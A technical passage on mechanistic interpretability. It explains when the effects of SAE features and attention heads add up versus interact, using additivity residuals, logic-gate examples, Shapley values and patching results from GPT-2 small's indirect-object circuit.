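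The exceptions came from chemistry. Water has none of the distinctive properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and the taste of sugar of lead is not the sum of the tastes of its ingredients. Mill concluded that one can calculate the effect of an untried combination in mechanics but has to do the experiment in chemistry. The same distinction applies to features. If 16 features are composable in the strict sense, a researcher can predict the response to all 65,536 subsets from 17 runs (the empty run and one for each feature). Otherwise the researcher has to test combinations.

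Mill also observed that a combination can be additive in some respects but not others. The weight of a chemical compound equals the total weight of its elements, but its taste does not follow from theirs. Whether a set of features composes likewise depends on the response being measured. A set might compose for the choice between two names but not for the grammar of the sentence.

Mill thought chemistry might eventually become predictable. He called the new laws that appear in a combination "heteropathic", and held that they can themselves combine by addition. We may therefore be able to predict a complex mixture from simple compounds even when we cannot predict it from its elements. Measuring the interactions between pairs of features and adding them to the features' individual effects relies on a similar idea.

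Mill treated proportionality between cause and effect as a special case of the same principle, because doubling a force means combining two equal forces. Proportionality therefore fails wherever composition fails. For example, a certain amount of heat may expand a body, twice as much may melt it, and three times as much may decompose it. Doubling the strength of a steering vector may likewise fail to double its effect, even though only one direction is involved.

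### The SAE Additivity Residual

Ma and colleagues turned the question of how nearly effects add up into a measurement, the SAE Additivity Residual (SAR). For each prompt, they measure g(S) for many random subsets S of the 16 chosen features, giving every feature an independent one-in-two chance of staying. They then look for the additive formula that fits the responses best:

a(S) = θ₀ + sum over i in S of θᵢ

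The θ's are the numbers that make the average squared error as small as possible. The first-order residual is the share of the variance that this formula leaves unexplained:

SAR₁ = average of [g(S) − a(S)]² ÷ variance of g(S)

A value of 0.05 means the best additive formula explains 95 per cent of the variation in the response.

| Features retained | Response | Best additive fit | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
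| None | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| a | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| b | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| a and b | 5 | 4.5 | +0.5 |

The average squared error is 0.25 and the variance of the four responses is 3.5, so SAR₁ is about 0.07.

The next step adds a term θᵢⱼ for each pair of features, which applies only when S contains both. Sixteen features form 120 pairs, so the formula now has 137 coefficients. SAR₂ is the share of variance that remains unexplained after adding the pair terms, and SAR₁ − SAR₂ is the additional share they explain. In the two-feature example, the pair term explains all the remaining variance, so SAR₂ is 0.

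Ma and colleagues prove that these residuals measure interaction exactly, provided each feature stays or goes independently of the others. The interaction of i and j against a background S′ of other retained features is

Δᵢⱼ(S′) = g(S′ with i and j) − g(S′ with i) − g(S′ with j) + g(S′)

The pairwise part of the residual is then

SAR₁ − SAR₂ = sum over pairs of (average of Δᵢⱼ over backgrounds)² ÷ (16 × variance of g)

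In the example, the interaction is 5 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 2, and 2² ÷ (16 × 3.5) gives 0.07 again. The formula averages the interaction over backgrounds before squaring it, so a pair whose interaction is +2 in half the backgrounds and −2 in the other half contributes nothing at the pairwise level. That variation comes from interactions among three or more features and remains in SAR₂.

A further result identifies a case in which the residual must be zero. Suppose the response is an affine function of the activation h, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum of its entries, c + w·h. Write h₀ for the activation with all the chosen features removed and δᵢ for the contribution of feature i. Then

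g(S) = c + w·h₀ + sum over i in S of w·δᵢ

which is already an additive formula, so SAR₁ = 0. A nonzero residual therefore shows that the rest of the network is not affine over the activations tested. A zero residual does not show that the network is affine in general, because those activations cover only the few directions that the chosen features span. Any smooth function is also nearly affine over a small enough range, so gentler interventions should give lower residuals. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine settings.

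Their other theorem concerns ranking, which matters to someone who wants the best combination of features but does not need its exact score. It bounds how often the fitted formula puts two randomly drawn subsets in the wrong order, counting a mistake more heavily when their true responses are further apart. This weighted share of mistakes cannot exceed the residual, because the formula can only reverse two subsets if its error on the difference between their responses is at least as large as the difference itself. However, a large residual does not imply a bad ranking. In the two-feature example, the fit leaves 7 per cent of the variance unexplained and still puts all four subsets in the right order.

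Ma and colleagues fit the coefficients on 256 subsets and test them on 128 others, so the residual they report includes both the interaction and some error from estimating the coefficients. This error is a bigger concern for the pairwise formula, which estimates 137 numbers from the same 256 subsets. Its residual still changed by about 21 per cent when the number of fitting subsets rose from 224 to 256, and Ma and colleagues do not treat it as a precise value.

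### Fitted effects and measured effects

A low residual means that some set of coefficients predicts the responses well when added together, but those coefficients may differ from the effects the features have on their own. In the two-feature example, the additive formula explains 93 per cent of the variance, even though the features' measured individual effects of 1 and 2 add up to only 3 and their joint effect is 5.

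The fitted coefficients in that example, 2 and 3, sum to 5, but this is not evidence of composability. Each coefficient is the average of a feature's effect with and without the other feature, and for two features these averages always sum to the joint effect. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, extends this guarantee to any number of features. Shapley values therefore add up to the whole effect whether or not the features interact.

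With more features, the gap between fitted and measured effects can become extreme. Suppose the response is 0 when three or fewer of 16 features are present and rises by 1 for each feature beyond the third. Each feature has an effect of 0 on its own, and all 16 together have an effect of 13. The formula "number of features minus 3" is additive and wrong only when fewer than three features are present, which happens in about 0.2 per cent of random subsets. SAR₁ is below 0.001, so by this measure the features compose almost perfectly, even though their measured single effects add up to 0 rather than 13.

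The choice of subsets causes this. A random subset drawn from 16 features usually contains about eight of them, so SAR measures what features do alongside several others, while single-feature runs measure what each does alone. Neither test replaces the other, since random subsets can expose interactions that happen to cancel when all the features are present. Supporting a claim that single effects predict joint ones requires running each feature alone and reporting the sum of the effects.

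### The scale of the response

Effects can add up on one scale but not on another, as the earlier comparison of logits and probabilities showed. They can also multiply the odds, which are the probability of the right answer divided by the probability of the wrong one. Suppose the odds start at 1, feature a doubles them, and feature b multiplies them by 4, each regardless of the other. The table shows the same four runs on three scales, with log-odds in base 2 so that each unit is one doubling of the odds.

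| Scale | Neither | a | b | Both | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Log-odds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The features seem to reinforce each other on the odds scale and to be partly redundant on the probability scale, but they don't interact on the log-odds scale. The network did the same thing in all three cases. With two possible answers, the logit difference is the natural log of the odds, so effects that multiply the odds add up in the logit difference.

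Changing the base of the logarithm doesn't affect additivity. Ma and colleagues show that SAR stays the same when the response is multiplied by a constant or has a constant added to it, but nonlinear rescalings, such as converting log-odds to probability, can change it. Most of their responses are logit differences, but their steering experiment uses the share of multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly. A small change in a logit may or may not flip an answer, so the change of scale could partly explain a higher residual for steering.

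Some interactions remain whatever units we choose for the response, so additivity is not only a matter of choosing convenient units. Suppose a model judges film reviews, and the response is the logit of "negative" minus the logit of "positive". Feature a represents negation, and feature b represents the adjective "terrible" in place of "good". The responses might be −3 for "good", +1 for "not good", +3 for "terrible" and −1 for "not terrible". Negation then raises the response when the adjective is "good" and lowers it when the adjective is "terrible".

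Let φ be any rescaling that always turns a higher response into a higher value. For effects to add on the new scale, negation would have to cause the same change in both backgrounds:

φ(1) − φ(−3) = φ(−1) − φ(3)

The left side is positive because 1 is greater than −3, and the right side is negative because −1 is less than 3, so no such φ exists. The argument also applies to a feature that has an effect in one background and none in the other, as "Nobel" does with and without "Peace".

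If each of two features raises the response both with and without the other, lowers it in both cases, or leaves it unchanged in both, some increasing rescaling of the response makes their effects add. Finding such a scale after the experiment is therefore weak evidence about a single pair. It would be much stronger evidence for 16 features, because one rescaling would have to work for all 65,536 subsets. A researcher can avoid this problem by choosing the response measure before the experiment.

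### Parts that work in sequence

Interpretability researchers also use "composition" in a wider sense that need not involve sums. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, call a system compositional if the meaning of the whole follows from the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. They draw a model as a diagram of boxes joined by wires, where one box's output can be the next box's input, and addition is only one way to fit boxes together.

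Parts in sequence can fail a test of additivity even when a researcher understands them completely. Suppose one part doubles its input and the next multiplies the result by 4, so an input of 1 produces 8. If removing a part means letting its input through unchanged, the output is 1 with neither part, 2 with only the first, 4 with only the second, and 8 with both. These are the same values as in the odds example, and the separate effects again sum to 4, while the combined effect is 7. If removing a part means setting its output to zero, each part is necessary and neither has any effect alone. In both cases, knowing the two parts and how they connect is enough to predict every output.

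Transformers combine both kinds of composition. A note in the 2024 updates from Anthropic follows the path in a one-layer model from a token's embedding through an attention head to the logits. Apart from normalisation, the effect of fully attending to a token is a product of matrices:

(embedding to logits) = W_U W_O W_V W_E

W_E produces the embedding, W_V and W_O belong to the head, and W_U turns the result into logits. These matrices compose in sequence, so removing either W_V or W_O removes the head's whole contribution. Different heads in the layer add their outputs to the residual stream, so their direct contributions to the logits add up, again apart from normalisation. In a deeper model, later layers also take the outputs of earlier heads as input. When one head feeds into another this way, comparing the effect of removing both with the effects of removing each separately can show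 an interaction that comes from their sequential connection.

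## Why neither property implies the other

Necessity does not imply composability, because two parts that work in sequence can both be necessary even though neither has any effect alone. For the two properties to be independent, all four combinations must be possible (both, necessity alone, composability alone, and neither), and two features are enough to construct an example of each.

Let a and b each equal 1 when its feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and let the response g depend only on a and b. The response with both features present is g(ab). The behaviour counts as present when g is at least a threshold t. Every response in these examples is a whole number, so this agrees with the earlier definition if τ = t − ½.

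### Four cases with two features

| Response | t | Effects of removing a, b from the full run | Effects of adding a, b to the empty run | Joint effect | Necessary? | Composable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | Both | Yes |
| a + b | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | Neither | Yes |
| 2ab (AND) | 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2 | Both | No |
| 2max(a, b) (OR) | 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2 | Neither | No |

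With g = a + b, removing either feature leaves a response of 1. Each feature is therefore necessary if the threshold t is 2, but neither is if t is 1. Their effects add up at both thresholds because composability doesn't involve a threshold. With AND, each feature has an effect only when the other is present, so the effects of adding each one alone sum to 0, while adding both has an effect of 2. With OR, each feature alone produces the whole effect of 2, so the separate effects sum to 4.

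Composability does not imply necessity, but it makes necessity easy to predict. A feature in a strictly composable set is necessary exactly when its effect is larger than the margin, g(full) − t. If three features have effects of 3, 2 and 1 and t is 4, the full response is 6 and the margin is 2, so only the feature with an effect of 3 is necessary. A researcher could work this out from the addition effects, without removing anything from the full run. The same method fails for AND, where both features have addition effects of 0 but are necessary.

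Knowing whether the behaviour is present in each of the four runs does not settle composability. AND gives the same pattern as a + b with t = 2, because the behaviour needs both features in each case. OR likewise gives the same pattern as a + b with t = 1, where either feature is enough. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the size of the response.

The proof therefore depends on a graded response. Suppose a researcher records only 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one on a single prompt. If the features' effects add up and take the response from 0 to 1, one feature must supply the whole effect and the others nothing. This rules out one of the four combinations, since two features cannot be both necessary and composable, but neither property implies the other even on this scale.

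### Removal effects minus addition effects

In the table, the removal and addition effects are equal for the sum, and differ in opposite directions for AND and OR. Subtracting one from the other for feature a gives

[g(ab) − g(b)] − [g(a) − g(empty)] = g(ab) − g(a) − g(b) + g(empty)

The right-hand side is the interaction, I. Swapping a and b leaves I unchanged, so the gap is the same for both features even if one has a much larger effect than the other. The gap is 0 for the sum, +2 for AND and −2 for OR.

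Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe a gap between noising and denoising that has the same form. Their a is one component, and their b is everything that carries information around it, including the residual stream and the other heads in its layer. They split the total effect into the effect of a alone, the effect of b alone, and the interaction between them. For AND the split is 2 = 0 + 0 + 2, and for OR it is 2 = 2 + 2 − 2.

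The identity holds only if removal and addition switch the feature between the same two values. In Khemais's additive model, patching and deletion insert different values, so the difference between their effects is not an interaction.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the pattern to sort a circuit's edges, which are the connections between its components. They call the three rules ADDER, AND and OR gates. Noising can find every edge of an ADDER or AND gate, and denoising can find every edge of an ADDER or OR gate. An edge that only noising finds therefore belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER gate. The sorting depends on cut-offs, because if the noising search keeps many more edges than the denoising search, some ADDER edges will look like AND edges.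 Chen and colleagues limit this problem by keeping about the same number of edges in both searches.

The sorting does not cover XOR, where the response is 2 when exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise. Adding a to the empty run raises the response by 2, and removing a from the full run also raises it by 2, so the removal effect is −2 and the interaction is −4. A search that measures only the size of a change would detect the edge in both tests and label it additive.

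A further test by Chen and colleagues would catch the mistake. In GPT-2 small, they removed one or two edges leading into the same component and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. For AND gates, removing two edges changed the probabilities about as much as removing one. For OR gates, removing one edge changed them little, and for ADDER gates, removing two changed them significantly more than removing one. With XOR, removing both edges would undo the change caused by removing one.

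### Why an additive fit can look good

With only two features, the first-order SAR, the share of variance that the best additive formula leaves unexplained, equals I² ÷ (16 × variance of g).

| Rule | Neither | a | b | Both | Interaction | Variance | SAR₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 | 0.75 | 1/3 |
| OR | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0.75 | 1/3 |
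| XOR | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −4 | 1 | 1 |

The best additive formula for AND, −½ + a + b, misses each of the four responses by ½ but explains two thirds of the variance. Yet the two removal effects sum to 4, twice the joint effect. Both results are correct because the formula's coefficient of 1 for each feature is the average of the addition effect, 0, and the removal effect, 2. Across the four runs, the presence of a raises the average response from 0 to 1, so a formula that uses this average can explain much of the variation.

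The removal effects involve no averaging. Each measures a feature's effect only when the other feature is present, which is when that effect is largest. Each includes the whole interaction, so adding them counts the interaction twice.

The best formula for OR is ½ + a + b, with the same coefficients and SAR₁ as AND. A residual of one third can therefore occur when both features are necessary or when neither is. A researcher needs the sign of the interaction to tell these cases apart.

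With XOR, each feature raises the response by 2 in one background and lowers it by 2 in the other. Each feature's average effect is therefore 0, and the best additive formula is the constant 1, which explains none of the variation in the response. The earlier example of "not" and "terrible" in a film review is close to this case, with a SAR₁ of 0.8.

### Shares of responsibility

*The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 1974) argues that when causes interact, we cannot meaningfully say how much of the effect each one is responsible for. The same argument would apply to features that interact to produce a behaviour. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can compare their contributions by counting the bricks each one laid. But if one man only prepares the mortar while his partner does all the bricklaying, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick would be a meaningless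 way to divide the credit. On this view, it is just as meaningless to ask how much of a plant's height comes from water and how much from fertilizer.

When an effect requires two features together, as in a logical AND, a removal test attributes 100 per cent of the effect to each feature, because removing either one eliminates it. An addition test attributes none of the effect to either feature, because adding one alone does not produce it.

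The usual statistical solution is to divide up the variation in an outcome instead of the outcome itself. Lewontin objected that this answers a different question, and that the answer depends on the population. His main target was heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that statisticians attribute to genes. A trait could have a heritability of 100 per cent in one population, but a simple change of environment could still alter it completely.

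SAR has the same dependence, because somebody has to choose how often each feature is present. Suppose each feature stays independently with probability p. For AND and OR, the general formula from Ma and colleagues then simplifies to

SAR₁ for AND = (1 − p) ÷ (1 + p)

SAR₁ for OR = p ÷ (2 − p)

Suppose features a and b are each present independently with probability p. At p = ½, the additive formula misses one third of the variance in both AND and OR. At p = 0.9, it misses about 5 per cent of the variance in AND and 82 per cent in OR, and at p = 0.1 the two figures swap. Only the frequency of the features changes, not how they combine to produce the behaviour. Under AND, if a is present in every run, b accounts for all the variation in the behaviour, although a is just as necessary.

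Lewontin also noted that removing a source of variation can increase the total variation. With AND, for example, the output's variance is 0.75 when each feature is present half the time, but it rises to 1 when feature a is always present and only b varies.

The choice of sample doesn't change a feature's effect if that effect is additive, meaning it is the same in every background. Lewontin argued that an additive model, often defended as a first approximation, approximates the truth only near the average of the sample. In the SAR experiments, that average is far from the full run, where researchers test necessity.

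Researchers can still understand causes that interact. Lewontin wanted geneticists to study the norm of reaction, a table of the trait that results from each combination of genotype and environment. Geneticists can't build this table for complex human traits because they can't raise the same genotype in many environments. Interpretability researchers are better placed because they can run the same prompt with any combination of features.

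### What Shapley values restore

Some researchers still want a single number for each feature. Shapley values provide one by dividing the joint effect according to a rule Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in the response when i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021) describes the Shapley value as a way to distribute a network's output fairly among its input variables.

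With two features, feature a comes first in one order and second in the other, so its Shapley value is the average of its addition effect and its removal effect. The Shapley value is 1 for each feature under the sum, AND and OR, and 0 for each under XOR.

Shapley values restore shares that always sum to the joint effect, are equal for interchangeable features, and don't depend on how often each feature is present in a sample. This partly resolves Lewontin's objection, but by adopting a convention. The person who mixes the mortar and the bricklayer would each get credit for half the wall, which may be a fair way to divide their pay even though neither would have built half the wall alone.

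The Shapley values still do not predict the effect of an intervention. A value of 1 would suggest that removing one of the two features leaves a response of 1. This is correct for the sum, but the actual response is 0 for AND and 2 for OR. For XOR, the values of 0 make the features look irrelevant, although removing either one from the full run produces the behaviour. The Shapley values therefore do not show which features are necessary or whether they compose.

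Shapley values also depend on how finely a researcher divides the features. Suppose a larger SAE dictionary represents b as two features, b₁ and b₂, and the response is 2 only when a, b₁ and b₂ are all present. Each feature then has a Shapley value of 2/3. The value for a was previously 1, although its role in the network is the same.

### More than two features

With more features, interactions can involve three or more at once. The Möbius expansion separates them by giving each set of features T a term μ(T), which is whatever part of its response the smaller sets leave unexplained:

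μ(T) = g(T) − sum of μ(R) over every smaller subset R of T

Here μ(empty) is g(empty), μ(a) is the addition effect of a, and μ(ab) is the interaction I. For three features,

μ(abc) = g(abc) − g(ab) − g(ac) − g(bc) + g(a) + g(b) + g(c) − g(empty)

The terms for all subsets of S, including S itself, sum to g(S). Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) proves that the Shapley value divides each term equally among the features in its subset.

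Strict composability means that μ(T) is 0 for every set of two or more features. Necessity depends on a sum of terms. As *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) shows, the effect of adding feature i to a set C is the sum of μ(R with i) over all subsets R of C. If C is empty, this is just μ(i). If C contains all the other features, it is the removal effect from the full run and includes every term that involves i. The two-feature identity therefore becomes

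removal effect of i − addition effect of i = sum of μ(T) over every T that contains i and at least one other feature

Matching removal and addition effects establish composability for two features but not for three, because interactions among three features can cancel. Suppose the response depends only on how many of three features are present, and is 0, 1, 3 and 4 for none, one, two and three. Adding any one feature when none are present raises the response by 1, and removing any one when all three are present lowers it by 1, so the two effects match for every feature. But the joint effect of all three is 4, while their individual effects sum to 3.

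Researchers who study ablation often start the expansion from the intact run instead and combine removals. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this, as do Vaidyanathan and colleagues for sets of components. For two features, the pair term is then the effect of removing both minus the sum of the effects of removing each alone, which is −2 for AND and +2 for OR. These signs are the reverse of those used here, so a reported negative interaction may mean that two components need each other.

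The starting point also affects how complicated a rule looks. If any one of 16 features is enough to produce the behaviour, the expansion from the empty run has 65,535 nonzero terms, not counting the constant. The expansion from the intact run has one, because the behaviour fails only when all 16 features are removed. The counts are swapped if the behaviour needs all 16.

Gong and colleagues use their expansion to find backups, which look the same as irrelevant features when removed one at a time from the intact run. They compare the effect of removing each candidate before and after the main components are removed, and prove that the change equals the sum of all the candidate's interactions with the removed set. Measuring this change takes two runs per candidate plus two shared runs, regardless of how many features are in the removed set. Because the method measures only the sum, it can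 miss interactions that cancel out.

### The factorial experiment

A researcher can separate necessity from composability by running the model with every combination of the chosen features kept or removed, which statisticians call a full factorial experiment. Two features, A and B, require four runs: with both, without A, without B, and with neither.

The test needs the last run, with both features removed. Suppose the intact response is 2, removing either feature alone reduces it to 0, and t is 2, so both features are necessary. If removing both also gives 0, the rule is AND and the features don't compose. If removing both gives −2, each feature adds 2 whether or not the other is present, and they compose perfectly. The single removals give the same results in both cases.

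Finding which of K features are individually necessary takes the intact run and K runs that each remove one feature. If the features compose, every other response can be calculated from the empty run and K runs that each add one feature. Checking those predictions for every subset takes all 2ᴷ runs, because any untested subset could be an exception. Computing μ(full) also takes all 2ᴷ runs, because it adds or subtracts the response of every subset once. Ten features need 1,024 runs per prompt, and the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small would need about 2 × 10⁴³.

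The number of runs needed falls sharply if large interactions are rare. If no interaction involves more than two features, 137 runs determine all the terms for 16 features. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) provides some evidence for sparsity, reporting an experiment in which only a few of the 2ⁿ terms for the n input variables of a trained network were large. But that result concerns inputs, not internal features, and the OR example shows that redundancy can make an expansion dense or sparse depending on where it starts.

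Random sampling does not need this assumption. Ma and colleagues use 384 subsets per prompt, less than 0.6 per cent of the 65,536 possible. That is enough to estimate how well a formula with 17 coefficients predicts a typical subset, because the accuracy of an average depends mainly on the number of samples, not on how many subsets exist.

A random sample can still miss the runs that matter most for necessity. Suppose a behaviour needs all 16 features, so the response is 2 in the full run and 0 in every other run. Every feature is necessary, and the true SAR₁ is above 0.999. But a random sample of 384 subsets has a 99.4 per cent chance of missing the full run. If it does, every sampled response is 0 and so is the estimated SAR₁, which would wrongly indicate that the features compose perfectly.

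Adding the intact run, the empty run, the 16 single removals and the 16 single additions would fix this with only 34 more runs, but the random subsets would still be needed. For example, if the response with zero, one, two, three and four of four features present is 0, 1, 3, 3 and 4, then every single addition or removal has an effect of 1 and the joint effect is 4, as composability predicts. The interaction appears only in the runs with exactly two features.

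## Attention heads that matter only in company

Some attention heads in GPT-2 small behave much like the AND and OR rules. Removing certain heads has a large effect while adding them alone has almost none, and other heads show the reverse. The clearest examples come from the circuit that completes the earlier test sentence, "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because the answer, "Mary", is the indirect object of "gave".

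### The circuit and its heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced most of this behaviour to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. The circuit finds the names in the sentence, rules out the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. Over 100,000 test sentences, the intact model's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the wrong one, and it was higher in 99.3 per cent of cases.

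| Heads | Number | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repetition |
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", use that copy to signal the same repetition |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the last word, use the signal to turn the name movers away from "John", the subject |
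| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over from the name movers when those are removed |

The negative name movers work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that they limit the cost of confident mistakes.

Wang and colleagues removed heads by mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names, such as "Anna and Tom went to the store. Kate gave a bottle of milk to". This average preserves information about the grammar but not about the repeated name. Averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, because all of them repeat one.

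The circuit contains only attention heads, although the feed-forward blocks matter too. Wang and colleagues found that the model still did the task well when they removed any single feed-forward block other than the first, but failed when they removed all the blocks after the first.

### Natural and pure indirect effects

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head in both directions on 1,000 pairs of prompts, each pairing a clean prompt with a corrupted one that had the same wording but three unrelated names. Their terms come from causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Here the cause is the change of prompt, and the intermediate variable is one head's output.

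Let Y(p, q) be the response when the model runs on prompt p but the head's output comes from prompt q. Then

natural indirect effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)

pure indirect effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

Noising measures a head's natural effect, and denoising measures its pure effect. The pure effect contains only what passes through the head, because everything around the head keeps its corrupted value. The natural effect minus the pure effect is therefore the head's interaction with the rest of the network. Terminology varies, and Judea Pearl's original definition of the natural indirect effect matches what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the pure effect.

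### Interaction as curvature

The size of the interaction depends on the prompts as well as the network. Let δ_M be the difference in the head's output between the two prompts. Let δ_B be the difference in everything that reaches the same point in the residual stream without passing through the head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the response with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. It measures how sharply the response curves. Suppose the stream is a single number z that starts at 0, and the response is z², whose second derivative is 2. If the head moves z by 1 and everything else moves it by 3, the interaction is 4² − 1² − 3² + 0² = 6. This equals the head's shift times the second derivative times the other shift, or 1 × 2 × 3.

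The interaction is zero if changing the prompt leaves either the head's output or everything around the head unchanged. It is also zero if the effects of the two changes add, as they do when the rest of the network is affine over that region. Positive and negative curvature can also cancel, which makes the interaction zero.

The formula implies that similar prompts produce small interactions. In a task where one word changes from singular to plural, ranking GPT-2 small's heads by natural effect and by pure effect gave a rank correlation of 0.996. In the indirect object task, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names.

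A small interaction does not show that heads work independently. Both prompts in a swapped pair contain a repeated name, so comparing them hides much of the computation that detects repetition. None of the four induction heads would be among the 26 heads with the largest natural effects when the names are swapped, but one ranks second when the names are unrelated.

Interactions are also rare in Tracr models, which are transformers made by translating a program directly into weights. In 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component they tested. Many benchmarks for circuit-finding methods use these models, so they may not test how well a method handles interactions.

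### Links in a chain

With unrelated names, the heads in GPT-2 small differ sharply by role. L5H5 means head 5 in layer 5, counting both from zero.

| Head | Role | Natural effect | Pure effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L5H5 | Induction | 1.082 | 0.020 | +1.062 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | 0.544 | 0.000 | +0.544 |
| L4H11 | Previous-token | 0.451 | 0.001 | +0.451 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | 1.214 | −0.021 | +1.236 |
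| L9H9 | Name mover | 0.294 | 2.575 | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | −0.473 | 1.085 | −1.558 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.249 | −1.614 | +0.365 |

All nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads rank in the top 26 by natural effect, but only one of them, L5H5, ranks in the top 26 by pure effect, in 19th place. A researcher who tested heads only by adding them to corrupted runs would miss most of the heads that detect the repeated name.

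Adding these heads does so little because the corrupted prompt, which is about Anna, Tom and Kate, contains neither "Mary" nor "John". The heads supply information about which name to avoid. Even if that information redirects the name movers, they can only copy a name from the corrupted prompt, so the difference between "Mary" and "John" barely changes.

Removing heads in pairs shows that they depend on one another in series. Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired each of the four S-inhibition heads with each of the nine heads that detect repetition. In all 36 pairs, each head mattered less once the other was gone. For example, replacing L5H5 lowers the response by 1.08 in the intact model but by only about 0.58 after L8H6 is gone, because L8H6 passes on part of the signal that L5H5 helps to produce.

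A positive interaction can also involve a harmful head. The negative name mover L10H7 does less harm when L8H6 is absent. Removing L10H7 raises the response by 1.25 in the intact model, but by only 0.62 after L8H6 has been removed. This is probably because L8H6 directs L10H7 towards "Mary", just as it directs the name movers.

### Name movers that seem dispensable

L9H9 shows the opposite pattern. Adding its clean output to a corrupted run raises the response by 2.575, more than any other head. Removing it from a clean run lowers the response by only 0.294, the 12th largest drop. For L9H6, the two tests even imply effects in opposite directions, because adding it and removing it both raise the response.

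The separate addition effects of the three name movers sum to 4.48, and their separate removal effects sum to 0.20. Under most reasonable thresholds, none of the three would count as individually necessary, even though their function is to copy the right name. Overdetermination explains part of this, because other heads also copy "Mary".

The negative name movers probably explain more of it. In the intact model they lower the score of "Mary", but they may stop doing so when a name mover stops raising it. The corrupted prompt doesn't contain "Mary", so they have nothing to attend to and don't offset L9H9's contribution. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that once all three name movers are gone, removing L10H7 lowers the response by 0.27 instead of raising it by 1.25.

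### Why removing every head costs less than removing the circuit

Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads with their values on the corrupted prompt lowered the logit difference by 3.68. Replacing only the 26 circuit heads lowered it by 4.75. On 860 of the 1,000 pairs, replacing only the circuit heads lowered it more than replacing all the heads.

The 118 heads outside the circuit account for the difference. Replacing them lowers the response by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already gone. The heads therefore help in the first case and push the output towards "John" in the second, a change in effect of 2.52. Replacing the circuit and these heads together lowers the response by 3.68, which equals 4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 apart from rounding.

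If the intact logit difference on these prompts is close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues reported, replacing every head leaves it near zero. This is expected, because no head then carries information about either name to the end of the sentence. Replacing only the circuit leaves it at about −1.2, so the model prefers the wrong name. The figure of 4.75 therefore overstates the circuit's contribution, because it includes the amount by which the remaining heads lower the logit difference when the circuit is replaced.

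### Self-repair

Self-repair is the tendency of a network's output to survive an ablation because other components change their contributions. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, trace the idea through several studies. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B compensate for one another, and named this the Hydra effect. They also found that late feed-forward blocks lower the score of the leading token. When an earlier layer stops raising that score, these blocks lower it by less.

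Layer normalisation can also contribute to self-repair by amplifying the remaining signal when a component's output is removed. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda attributed part of self-repair to this rescaling and part to a small number of neurons that normally oppose an earlier head.

Gong and colleagues measured self-repair in the indirect object circuit by setting heads to zero. The intact logit difference on their prompts was 2.57.

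| Heads removed | Sum of separate drops | Drop when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Within each group, the effects of removing heads separately nearly add up to the effect of removing the whole group. But removing both groups together has an effect 0.72 larger than the sum of the two group effects. A researcher who tested only the name movers for composability would have found little discrepancy.

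Even the eleven heads together are not clearly necessary. Removing them leaves about half the logit difference, and the model is still 71 per cent accurate.

Gong and colleagues also measured how much each group writes directly towards "Mary" and away from "John". The name movers contributed 2.52 in the intact model and nothing after their removal. The backups' contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11, while that of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39, a gain of 1.16. The backups therefore supplied only about half of the compensation, and L10H7's change of sign suggests that the negative name movers account for much of the rest.

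### Conditional co-ablation

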